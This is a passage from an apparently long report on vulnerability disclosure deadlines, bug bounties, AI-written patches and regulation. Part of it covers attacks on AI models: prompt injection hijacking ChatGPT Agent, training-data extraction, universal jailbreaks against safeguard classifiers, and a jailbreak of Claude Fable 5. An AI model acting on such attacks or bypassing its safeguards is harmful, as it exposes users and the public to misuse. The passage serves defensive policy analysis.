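In the third row, the deadline halves the repair time but leaves everyone combined $100,000 worse off than no deadline, because users are exposed to a published flaw for 15 days. A 45-day deadline would have led to repair on the same day without that exposure.

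For the vendor to meet a deadline of T days, b must be at least K/(s × T²). That is $90,000 a day for a 30-day deadline and $360,000 a day for a 15-day one. Cheaper repairs reduce this minimum. If AI tools cut K to a quarter, losses of $22,500 a day would be enough to make the vendor meet the 30-day deadline.

The illustration leaves out patch quality. In the 2008 model by Arora and colleagues, the time a vendor is given affects both how fast the patch arrives and how good it is.

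### Whether deadlines have sped up repair

The best-known statistical study is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang. They applied survival analysis to records of ordinary software flaws from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that a vendor that hadn't yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on a given day once the flaw was published. If the chance had been a constant 1% a day before publication, the average remaining wait would fall from 100 days to about 40.

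This is a large effect, but it concerns publication itself, whereas a deadline is supposed to speed repair mainly beforehand, through the threat of publication. The flaws published early may also have differed from the others in ways the study couldn't fully adjust for.

Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzes the data, which cover 2001 to 2003, and shows how much the adjustments matter. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch published flaws. The post suggests that this was because finders reported the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer, or 63% in a later version of the model.

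Those percentages are doubtful. A positive coefficient in this type of model normally means a quicker patch, so under the post's own definitions, the published output would favor private reporting. The estimated effect also changes direction between 2001 and 2003, and the post describes the model's fit as very poor. The post neither confirms nor refutes the 2010 result.

Finders who adopted deadlines describe a big change in how quickly vendors fix flaws. Project Zero (2019, last updated July 2025) recalls that its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade before, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. With a 90-day deadline and a grace period available, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60, or 3%, without a patch.

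When the Zero Day Initiative introduced its first deadline, of six months, about 120 of its reports were unresolved and some were three years old, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*. It later cut the limit to 120 days. *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches* (Gorenc, 2022) credits this change with helping to reduce repair times but gives no figures.

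Some of this speed may have come from delaying fixes for other reports. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors gave its reports priority over those without a deadline. If a vendor only moves one flaw ahead of another, the finder's statistics improve but the vendor doesn't fix more flaws.

### Project Zero's falling averages

Ryan Schoen of Project Zero reported that in 2021 vendors took an average of 52 days to fix flaws the team found, down from "about 80 days 3 years ago". The earlier figure is for 2018, but the detailed data start in 2019, when the average was already 67 days. Readers can therefore check only 15 days of the roughly 28-day fall.

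| Vendor | Average days to fix, 2019 (flaws) | Average days to fix, 2021 (flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 (61) | 64 (11) |
| Microsoft | 85 (46) | 76 (16) |
| Google | 49 (26) | 53 (17) |
| Linux | 32 (12) | 15 (5) |
| All others | 63 (54) | 29 (14) |
| Total | 67 (199) | 52 (63) |

The 90-day deadline applied throughout, so its existence alone can't explain why repairs got faster. Vendors may have slowly adapted to it, as Schoen suspects, or they may have improved their release processes for other reasons.

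The choice of targets could also have contributed to the fall. If each vendor's 2021 average is weighted by its number of flaws in 2019, about two-thirds of the fall comes from the "others" group. That group's 2021 average is based on only 14 flaws, and Schoen points out that Project Zero may have been looking at products from different companies by then.

### The trial of early announcements

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing each report within about a week of sending it. Tim Willis, who introduced the trial, said the announcement names the vendor, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. It was mainly meant to alert companies further down the supply chain. A phone maker that uses another firm's chip, for instance, would know to ask for the fix.

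Project Zero has published the dates of individual repairs but no evaluation of the trial. For reports sent from June to December 2025, the median repair time in its tracker was about 75 days and the average was about 81. The average for 2019 to 2021 was 61 days, but the team has since moved towards chips and their drivers, so the two periods aren't directly comparable.

By 3 November, vendors had fixed 57 of the 2026 reports, in a median of 42 days, according to Project Zero's second tracker. Another 44 were open and within their deadline, and six were overdue, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Including the open reports through survival analysis raises the median to about 71 days, close to the 2025 figure.

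The trackers can't show what the announcements achieved, because they contain almost no reports from before the trial. They also contain little information about the trial's main purpose, because they list the date a fix first reached a user's device as unknown for 46 of the 57 fixed flaws in 2026.

### When several people find the same bug

People who favor shorter deadlines start from the idea that a reported flaw no longer stays private for long. If there is a 1% chance each day that someone else finds it, the cumulative chance is 26% by day 30 and 60% by day 90.

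Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this as a reason for cutting its general limit from 90 days. It reports that rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve, but gives no rate.

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion among open-source security specialists, Stanley (2026) raised the possibility in late April of treating all AI-found flaws as already known. Bachmeyer (2026) later quoted a member of Red Hat's cryptography team who had seen several people independently report the same issue.

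These accounts don't establish how often a typical flaw is rediscovered. Duplicates should be most common in popular software, because many people search it with similar tools. ROI AI (2026), a company that had reported about a dozen flaws in the cloud software OpenStack, said nobody had yet told it that any were duplicates. It thought people were exaggerating the problem of duplicates.

Attackers can also work backwards from a patch. Anand used a language model to turn a published patch for React, a tool for building websites, into a working attack in 30 minutes. Most such attacks would probably take longer, because Anand is an experienced analyst and React's code is public. Even so, there is little value in waiting a month after releasing a patch to publish its technical details.

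Frequent rediscovery also changes the cost illustration. Suppose attackers find the flaw early and users lose $40,000 a day even before publication. The best repair time for everyone falls from 30 days to 15, but the vendor, which bears only a ninth of the losses, takes 45. If publication brings no further attacks, the vendor risks only bad publicity by missing a 30-day deadline, but that may be enough to speed the repair. If customers who read about the flaw make the vendor bear a quarter of the losses, it fixes the flaw on day 30.

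### What shorter deadlines could cost

Vendors may not be able to meet shorter deadlines. At the pace recorded in Project Zero's 2026 tracker, about 79% of flaws would still be open on day 30 and 57% on day 60. These figures are too pessimistic as a forecast, since vendors were working to a 90-day limit and would presumably speed up under a shorter one. Even so, to meet the 30-day limit, vendors would have to cut fix times by much more than the 15 days they cut between 2019 and 2021.

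In Schoen's data on open-source browsers, developers took an average of nine days to make a patch public and another 37 days to release it to users. For WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, the figures were 12 and 61 days. This suggests that vendors could meet shorter deadlines partly by releasing updates more often, without having to write patches faster. The release stage is usually already short for a hosted AI service, so there is less time to save there.

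Small open-source projects have fewer options. Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, described processes "bursting at the seams," with so many private reports that mistakes were revealing flaws too early. CERT/CC thinks a 45-day limit is already difficult for a large organization to meet and that a shorter one "won't realistically help the problem."

Anthropic has had trouble enforcing its own limit. In November 2026 it still had not published serious flaws that were past their 90-day deadline, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws had outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. The extra time may well have protected users, but vendors will take a deadline less seriously if they expect the finder to extend it.

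Vendors also told Project Zero that a strict deadline could lead them to fix less serious flaws before worse ones, and that a vendor who saw no chance of meeting it might stop trying. Silvanovich made the reduction gradual partly for these reasons.

A rushed patch may also fail to remove the flaw. In 2022, Gorenc reported a decline in patch quality, and the Zero Day Initiative responded with deadlines of 30 to 90 days for flaws left by faulty patches. He doesn't claim that deadlines caused the decline. A second, shorter deadline does at least discourage vendors from meeting the first with a superficial fix.

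Some flaws can't be fixed quickly by any single vendor. If the weakness is in an internet standard, many companies may have to agree on a change before anyone can safely adopt it. CERT/CC and Anthropic both allow for this in their deadlines. Project Zero extended its deadline to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

AI has weakened Project Zero's older defense of publishing unfixed flaws. In 2025, Project Zero argued that publication barely helped attackers, because turning a report into a practical attack took considerable skill and work. AI reduces that work, which makes both waiting and publishing more dangerous.

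### The Linux debate about publishing at once

In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, proposed making any security bug found by AI public. He argued that a bug anyone can find with ordinary AI tools isn't secret, and that handling it privately only makes it harder to fix. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* reports that people sending bugs to the private list couldn't see earlier reports, so maintainers spent time on duplicates, some of them about bugs fixed weeks earlier.

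In *Documentation*, a thread among kernel developers, Tarreau (2026) agreed with most of this. The security team had received up to three reports of the same bug within two days. But he wanted an exception for people who had put a lot of their own skill into a discovery and could reasonably think nobody else had made it.

Another participant, Joshua Peisach, objected that publishing a bug alerts people who weren't looking for it, even if anyone could have found it. Tarreau replied that criminals had probably found many of these bugs already, and that his own small model had found a recently published one without a hint. He proposed withholding working demonstrations to slow unskilled attackers.

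The kernel's rules now reflect that compromise. According to the Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, anyone who finds a bug with AI must treat it as public but must not publicly share the code that triggers it. For bugs that stay private, developers may hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. This limit doesn't cover the time taken to write the fix.

Even a short embargo may achieve little, as happened with a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag. According to The Decoder, its finder had agreed with the makers of Linux distributions to keep it secret for five days. Others who had found the same class of flaw published within hours, before any distribution had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

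Coopersmith (2026) listed maintainers of internet name servers among those moving in the same direction. Stanley was more cautious. He saw that public reports would let more people help with repairs, but colleagues told him that AI searches are still slow and expensive, so a flaw found by AI isn't necessarily easy to find. For the time being, he decided to discourage unnecessary secrecy but not end secrecy altogether.

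Immediate publication may also discourage some finders from reporting vulnerabilities. ROI AI said it would not have reported a serious OpenStack bug if it had known the project would make the report public.

The argument about outside help applies to open-source software for running AI agents, since anyone can propose a patch, but not to a closed model, which only its developer can change.

### Deadlines for flaws in models

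People who find vulnerabilities in AI models have tried waiting 90 days before publishing them. Before one such wait ended, OpenAI had blocked an attack that extracted ChatGPT's training data. An attack that extracted books still worked on some systems when its 90 days were up. Neither case shows how fast the companies would have acted without a deadline.

Deadlines suit many prompt injections fairly well because a vendor can often block the route by which data leaves, and publication warns customers who can restrict what an agent does. Rehberger's month of posts had mixed results. The ChatGPT leak was later fixed, but he mentioned no fix for Codex or Devin.

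Jailbreaks that help with weapons are a harder case. A software report may need more work before it becomes an attack, but a published jailbreak prompt works as soon as someone pastes it into the model. The developer may also bear very little of the harm. If it bears 1% of the losses in the illustration, publication would have to cause losses of $1 million a day before the developer would meet a 30-day deadline. The threat of publication would therefore pressure the developer only a little, at great risk to the public.

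A finder could instead publish only that the jailbreak exists, how serious it is, and how long the developer has known. This would hurt the developer's reputation without giving attackers the prompt. Project Zero's early announcements and the kernel's rule on demonstrations already separate disclosing a flaw from disclosing how to exploit it. But outsiders can't check the claim, so this approach works best for finders the public already trusts. Confidentiality agreements prevent participants in the private jailbreak bounties from doing even this without the company's consent.

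Transluce's policy similarly allows it to withhold details that would mainly help attackers. It may keep some attack prompts private so that it can later test whether the developer fixed the general weakness or only blocked the published examples. It may also warn other developers whose models could share the flaw. For a hosted model, protecting those other models is a better reason to delay the details after a repair than giving users time to update, since users have nothing to install.

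Many model flaws have no complete fix, so finder and developer may disagree about whether a repair meets the deadline. Separate deadlines for a mitigation and a root-cause fix would avoid some of these disputes. Thirty days is plausible for retraining a classifier or limiting an agent's tools, but much too short for training a new model. Alternatively, the finder can publish on a fixed date, as Project Zero now does, and describe whatever protection exists by then.

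A developer may also deny that there is anything to fix. In 2025, Project Zero's practice was to publish a report immediately if the vendor said it would not issue a patch, since the vendor was no longer treating the report as a vulnerability. Project Zero found that this made vendors assess its reports more carefully. Under that rule, Rehberger could have published his Codex report on the day OpenAI closed it, instead of waiting 53 days. The rule would be reckless for a dangerous jailbreak that a company had rejected only because its bounty excludes jailbreaks.

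For behavioral flaws, Transluce considers whether the developer has a feasible fix and is likely to apply it during the waiting period, and whether secrecy would help the public. If a chatbot encourages delusions, early publication may help users choose a safer product, while a 60-day wait would mostly protect the developer.

A deadline helps least once a developer has released a model's weights. Since the developer can't recall copies already downloaded, a working jailbreak may still be as dangerous after 90 days. The finder can still warn people who run the model in their own products, without revealing the prompt.

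## Bug bounties, supplied patches and help with repairs

A deadline gives the vendor more reason to fix a flaw quickly. Money can also speed up repairs, depending on what it pays for. Bounties pay for reports, so the vendor hears about more flaws. Other programs help with the repair itself by sending a finished patch with the report, lending engineers to a project or funding its maintainers.

In the earlier cost illustration, the vendor took 90 days to make the repair. A bounty doesn't shorten that time, because it changes neither the cost of the repair nor the vendor's share of the losses. Outside help would shorten it to 73 days if it covered a third of the repair cost, and to 45 days if it covered three-quarters.

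### What bounties buy

The main economic studies of bounties concern ordinary software. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of payments for flaws in two browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each. Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox, or $3,000 each. Each program cost about as much as one more security engineer, and the study estimated that bounties were 2 to 100 times as cost-effective as hiring experts to look for flaws.

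Higher pay brings in few extra reports. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for Good*, used HackerOne data to estimate that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to the reward is between 0.1 and 0.2. Doubling the reward would therefore bring in only 7% to 15% more valid reports. Many finders seem to care about things other than money, such as reputation and experience.

Returns also fall as a program ages. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart et al., 2017) studied 35 public programs on HackerOne. Once researchers had found the easy flaws, the chance of finding another fell so fast that higher rewards could hardly make up for it, so researchers had good reason to switch to newly launched programs. Sridhar and Ng also found that older programs received fewer valid reports. The decline may be smaller for AI companies, since each new model or agent gives researchers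 something new to test.

None of the three studies estimates whether paying for a report makes the vendor fix the flaw sooner, and no study of AI bounties appears to do so either. The effect would be hard to measure, because rewards rise with severity and vendors may fix severe flaws first anyway.

A bounty might speed up repair indirectly. A company that runs one needs staff to check reports, and an engineer may take a flaw more seriously once the company has paid for it. But vendors often pay before the repair, as Google did for the Gemini browsing flaw, and the reward then gives them no further reason to hurry. Paying only after the repair would make the finder wait longer for the money without costing the vendor anything.

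### What AI companies pay

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programs with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty vendors paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, often because they regarded their AI products as core assets. Four paid less, possibly because they thought the flaws did less harm or were easier to find. No vendor's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for an ordinary one.

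The largest AI companies announced these maximum rewards in 2025.

| Company | What it pays for | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exceptional security flaws in its products | $100,000 |
| OpenAI | The first universal jailbreak to pass a set of biology questions | $25,000 |
| Anthropic | A universal jailbreak that gets past its safeguard classifiers | $25,000 |
| Google | Flaws in its AI products | $30,000, including bonuses |
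| Microsoft | Flaws in Copilot | $30,000 |

Actual payments can be far lower, such as the $100 that Anthropic paid Guan for a flaw it had rated critical.

When Google launched its AI bounty in October 2025, it said it had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports over about two years. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of its classifiers. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to the four who got through every level. Neither company said how long it took to repair the weaknesses found.

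Vendors can also use bounties to ask for help with the repair. Piao and colleagues found that three of the vendors whose policies most encouraged AI reports also asked finders to suggest a mitigation. Asking takes the vendor almost no effort, but a finder outside the company may not know enough about the system to suggest a useful one.

### When reports arrive faster than people can check them

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, have had both bad and good experiences with vulnerability reports written by AI. According to figures collected by Lbath and colleagues, they confirmed only about 5% of the reports they received in 2025, so they had to check about 20 reports to find one real vulnerability.

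Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the project's bounty at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for sending bad reports. Later that year he said he was receiving many high-quality reports, though he considered most of the flaws low or medium severity.

Ending the bounty may have discouraged careless finders, but AI models also became much better at finding real bugs over the same period, so curl's experience doesn't show how much each contributed. It does suggest that a project can receive plenty of good reports without paying for them, which fits the weak response to higher rewards that Sridhar and Ng measured.

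Better reports can move the backlog from triage to repair without shortening it. Suppose a project receives 100 reports a month. If 5% are valid, the maintainers spend nearly all their checking time on false reports but have only five flaws to repair. If 50% are valid, they waste less of that time but have 50 flaws to repair, and each flaw usually takes a person longer to repair than to triage.

PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, has a similar problem. In the three and a half months from 1 July, its security team published 15 CVE records and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, could not be reproduced or did not describe a vulnerability (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). That is about one published vulnerability for every eight reports handled, and a backlog remained.

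Daubois writes that a false report can take as long to rule out as a real one takes to confirm. The team uses an OpenAI model to test whether an attack works as described and to group reports that share a cause, but a person tries to reproduce each flaw and makes every decision. He asks finders for the smallest script that triggers the problem and a clear account of what an attacker would gain. Finders most often neglect the account of the attacker's gain, though it determines the severity.

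Lbath and colleagues found two bug bounties that now require proof with every report, but they found no measurement of whether the rule helps. The rule should work well for ordinary bugs, where a short program can show a crash. For a jailbreak, the equivalent would be a record of repeated attempts, and someone would still need to judge whether the model's answers were dangerous.

Vendors of AI products probably face the same shift from checking to repair. A company that receives hundreds of jailbreaks can use a model to group those that differ only in wording, and it may be able to block a whole group with one classifier update. This is an advantage over ordinary software, where each separate bug usually needs its own patch.

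### How many reports lead to a fix

Lbath and colleagues compared nine programs that look for flaws in ordinary software by how many of their reports had led to fixes. They grouped the programs by how reports reach the code's owners.

| Program | Period or date | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Built into the owner's workflow** | | | | |
| OSS-Fuzz, Google's automatic testing service for open-source projects | Within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
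| **Selected reports to outside maintainers** | | | | |
| Project Zero | By February 2022 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI bug finder | By October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, another AI bug finder | By February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| **Bulk reports to outside maintainers** | | | | |
| syzbot, an automatic tester for the Linux kernel | Within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
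| Patch the Planet, run by OpenAI and Trail of Bits | By November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reports checked by a security firm | By November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, reports sent directly | By November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW, an AI agent that reports to bounties on HackerOne | By June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

The programs differ in other ways that affect the share fixed, so the gap does not by itself show that maintainers fix carefully selected reports and ignore bulk ones. Lbath and colleagues warn against attributing the gap to the route alone.

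The age of the reports could explain much of the difference in the share fixed. Suppose maintainers in two programs work equally fast, fixing 10% of the remaining reports every month. If the first program's reports are all a year old and the second's are all two months old, 72% of the first program's reports will have been fixed, but only 19% of the second's. Programs that expanded rapidly in 2026 have many young reports, while Project Zero's figure covers reports from 2019 to 2021, most of which were already old by February 2022.

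The figures for OSS-Fuzz and syzbot both count fixes within 90 days, so the age of the reports doesn't explain the gap between them. Both systems also predate AI bug finding. But the projects in OSS-Fuzz signed up for testing, so their maintainers were probably readier than most to act on the results. All of syzbot's reports concern one enormous project, the Linux kernel, and some affect old parts of it that nobody actively maintains.

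The age of the bug also matters. Continuous testing can catch a mistake while the person who made it still remembers the code. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company's researchers found three flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that were repaired within days of being introduced. A single scan of an old project may turn up a mistake from 2010 whose author left long ago.

False reports also lower the share of reports that get fixed, since they contain nothing to fix. Companies on HackerOne judged 72% of XBOW's 886 closed reports to be genuine. Leaving out the roughly 250 false ones raises the share fixed only from 12% to 16%, so most of XBOW's unfixed reports were either genuine or still waiting for a verdict.

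The two Anthropic rows make a somewhat fairer comparison because the same company sent both sets of reports. Maintainers had fixed 25% of the reports that a security firm had checked and 5% of those sent directly. Outside checking may well have helped, but the direct reports could be newer or less severe. Some of them may also have had no deadline, since Anthropic's disclosure deadlines do not apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed.

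The clearest gains came from companies that searched their own code. Lbath and colleagues cite three vendors that shipped many times more fixes after using AI to do this. They also found that the number of CVE records issued by vendors and projects for their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, compared with 1.6-fold for records from outside organizations such as bounty programs. Vendors and projects can repair the flaws they find in their own code without persuading anyone else to act. However, the number of fixes shipped doesn't show how many flaws remain.

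An AI company could apply this directly to its coding agents and other ordinary software. For jailbreaks, the equivalent is to run automated attacks against its own model and train the safeguards on the results, as OpenAI did for prompt injection in its Atlas browser agent.

### Sending the patch with the report

OpenAI launched Patch the Planet in June 2026 with Trail of Bits, a security company. Engineers first ask a project's maintainers what help they want. They then search the code with OpenAI's models, check each finding by hand, remove duplicates, correct the severity ratings, and write and test patches. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and when to disclose the flaws. OpenAI said that skipping the human review would add to the maintainers' backlog, because even its strongest models produced many false reports.

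At the launch, the engineers had worked on 19 projects, including curl and Python, and maintainers had accepted 37 patches, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Some of those patches added tests or features instead of fixing vulnerabilities. By 5 November, the program covered 72 codebases. Its dashboard, published with Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, gave these totals:

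- **Issues reported:** 2,055
- **No patch yet:** 1,376 (67%)
- **Patch written but not yet accepted:** 207 (10%)
- **Patch accepted:** 472 (23%)

A program designed to supply patches had about a quarter of its issues fixed, the same share as Anthropic's checked reports. But two-thirds of the issues had no patch, and maintainers had accepted 70% of the 679 patches supplied. The lack of patches appears to have held up more repairs than the difficulty of getting them accepted.

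Even the 70% is hard to interpret. The dashboard has no category for rejected patches, so it may leave some out. The engineers could also have written patches first for the simplest flaws or the most responsive projects. The dashboard gives no dates for individual issues, so outsiders can't tell whether flaws with patches were fixed sooner. The program could test whether patches speed repairs by choosing at random which confirmed flaws get a patch first, then comparing how long the fixes take.

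Maintainers' comments suggest that the help saved them work. One reported that the findings came with "working patches that only needed minor tweaks on our side," and others praised the engineers for understanding how the project worked. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so they aren't a fair sample. One favorable comment also suggests that time remains a problem: "It will take us a while to get through them all."

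Anthropic includes a patch or mitigation with its reports when it can, and agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. It also offers some maintainers free scans and six months of free access to its models. Lbath and colleagues recommend that finders send only confirmed reports with a proposed fix, and that funders spend more on reviewing and writing patches than on finding more flaws. They describe both recommendations as deductions not yet tested against public records.

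### The PHP repair

The most prominent repair under Patch the Planet fixed two critical flaws in PHP. Under certain conditions, either could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. AI helped find the flaws, but they were in ordinary software rather than in an AI model.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how one PHP vulnerability stayed open for about two years. The foundation is a nonprofit that employs some of PHP's developers. In 2024, one of them noticed the first signs of the flaw while fixing a different problem from a security audit. The security team thought it might be exploitable but knew of no practical attack.

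The team considered several repairs, each with a serious drawback. One might break existing programs, another might make servers easier to crash, and another would require changes to many third-party add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree. Few people knew that part of PHP well enough to do the work, and they had other responsibilities, so the repair repeatedly stalled and restarted. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure".

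The pace changed after outsiders showed how dangerous the flaw was:

- 30 July 2026: The security firm Calif begins an audit under Patch the Planet.
- 11 August: Calif reports a way to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reports the same underlying cause on the same day.
- 24 August: The security firm Wiz reports further ways to attack.
- 18 September: OpenAI reports more.
- 20 October: The flaws' CVE identifiers begin circulating online, two days before the planned release.
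- 21 October: PHP's maintainers release the patches.

The repair took 71 days from the August reports, or about two years from the first signs. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Greig reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release.

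Funding's contribution to the final speed is hard to determine. The foundation says several people could not have worked on the repair full time, and eventually through weekends and around the clock, without its funding. In its *Patch the Planet* post of 21 October, OpenAI credits PHP's maintainers with leading the fixes and the release, while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others contributed research, technical support and coordination.

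But the foundation had already created an additional security team in May and hired Daubois in July, and the repair became its top priority only after the reports of 11 August. Proof of a practical attack seems to have mattered at least as much as extra staff. The choice between imperfect repairs also could not be settled with money, and the security team has since begun changing its rules so that a majority can decide.

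Some AI flaws, such as the invisible-text weakness in Gemini, may stall for similar reasons. That weakness was fairly harmless when Rehberger first reported it. Demonstrating a serious attack may raise the priority of such a report more than describing a general weakness would, but the demonstration would also be more dangerous if it leaked.

After the PHP repair, OpenAI proposed a five-stage process for handling critical flaws in widely used software (summarized in Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by having AI models search for ways around it. They then warn organizations that need time to prepare, involve governments, tell more companies, and help users after the fix is released. Early warnings can protect many people, but each additional recipient might leak the information. OpenAI has asked outsiders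 how to balance this protection against the risk of leaks.

### Patches written by AI

AI can now write patches in large numbers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that, in one run, an OpenAI system found and confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that would let an ordinary user take full control of a computer, and generated a patch for each. Using the model cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw, according to Kovacs (2026) in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. That is close to the average amount Google paid for a single Chrome report in the 2013 study, a payment that covered no repair work.

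The $1.2 million doesn't include the maintainers' time. At two hours per patch, reviewing all 948 would take one person nearly a year of full-time work. The kernel has many maintainers to share this work, but most projects don't.

Review is necessary because a patch can pass a simple test without removing the flaw. The usual test reruns the input that caused the original crash and checks whether the program still crashes. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 11 patching agents on 213 flaws from 32 real projects, using more thorough tests. These tried other inputs that trigger the same flaw, ran the project's own tests, and checked whether the program still handled harmless inputs correctly.

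| Test | Share passed by the three best agents |
|---|---|
| The original crash no longer occurs | More than 97% |
| Related attacks also fail | 75–82% |
| The program also still works as intended | About half |

None of the agents solved 67 of the 213 tasks, even with larger budgets.

An earlier flaw in a version of the Ruby programming language shows how a patch can pass the simple test and still fail. The mistake was in the part that translates a program, but the crash happened later, when the program ran. An agent added a check where the crash occurred. This stopped the reported attack, but similar commands could still cause a crash, and some harmless programs would silently produce wrong results. The developers' patch corrected the translation step instead.

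The tasks in PATCHBENCH are harder than average because Shen and colleagues chose only flaws whose cause lay away from where the program crashed. They also moved old flaws into newer code so that agents couldn't repeat a published fix. In an earlier set of 300 tasks, about a quarter of the agents' patches were very similar to the developers' original ones. The results therefore show how agents handle difficult, unfamiliar flaws, not how often AI patches fail overall.

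AI patches appear to do better in practice. Lbath and colleagues cite a system that OpenAI runs for selected partners, where users later reversed only 0.53% of the fixes. They also cite an agent that adapts existing Linux fixes to older versions, and maintainers accepted all of its submitted patches. But the 0.53% probably misses some incomplete repairs, because people usually reverse a patch when it breaks something and would have no reason to reverse one that works smoothly but leaves the flaw open.

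The time saved depends on how often the patches are right. Suppose a maintainer needs eight hours to write a patch but only two to review one, and has to write one from scratch if the supplied patch is wrong. If half the supplied patches are right, each flaw takes an average of six hours, a saving of 25%. If 90% are right, it takes 2.8 hours, a saving of 65%. If the maintainer's time were the whole cost of repair in the earlier illustration, the vendor's 90 days would fall to 78 with half the patches right and to 53 with 90% right. A wrong patch that gets through review does far more harm, because everyone believes the flaw is gone.

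These results apply directly to bugs in the software around a model. They also apply to product changes that limit what a fooled model can do, although the earlier study of automated repairs by Ma and colleagues found that AI tools did worse on flaws that attackers exploit through a language model.

### Help with repairing models

Outsiders can't patch a closed model, so the most useful things to add to a jailbreak report may be variations of the attack and a test of whether each one still works. The person reporting the jailbreak could also include harmless requests that the repaired model should still answer, which would save the developer some work and reduce false alarms.

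The closest known example of direct help with an AI product involved government testers. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* described two flaws that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for a user. An attack that combined these flaws with hidden instructions to hijack the agent worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in.

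OpenAI said that it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. That would be much faster than the quickest coding-agent repair in Rehberger's series, which took 11 days. But OpenAI gave no dates for the report or the release, so outsiders can't check its claim. It also didn't explain whether it had removed the cause or only blocked the attack that CAISI demonstrated.

A fix within one business day is plausible for this kind of flaw. Part of the attack relied on conventional software bugs, which programmers could correct without retraining the model. CAISI was already collaborating with OpenAI's staff and could show them a working attack, so OpenAI probably skipped most of the usual triage, and a bounty would have done little to speed the repair.

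The UK's AI Security Institute helped OpenAI with a harder kind of repair by testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute's testers unusual access, including versions of its models with some protections removed, and received more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed software and retrained classifiers, among other repairs, but it didn't say how long they took. The time needed to retrain a classifier to block a jailbreak would be a better guide to how long most model repairs take than the time needed to fix the software bugs in ChatGPT Agent.

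## Government orders and legal duties

A government can order a company to repair or withdraw a product, whereas publication deadlines, bounties and supplied patches leave the vendor free to decide whether to fix a flaw. A law can also set duties before any particular flaw appears. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to an AI model for the first time, because of a jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

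### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers meant to block help with cyberattacks. When a classifier blocks a request, Opus, an older and weaker model, answers instead. Anthropic admitted at the launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests. Early data showed at least 95% of sessions never fell back to Opus, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

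The main dates below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) describes Amazon's part, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) covers the afternoon call.

- 9–11 June: Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, find a way around Fable's safeguards and tell Anthropic.
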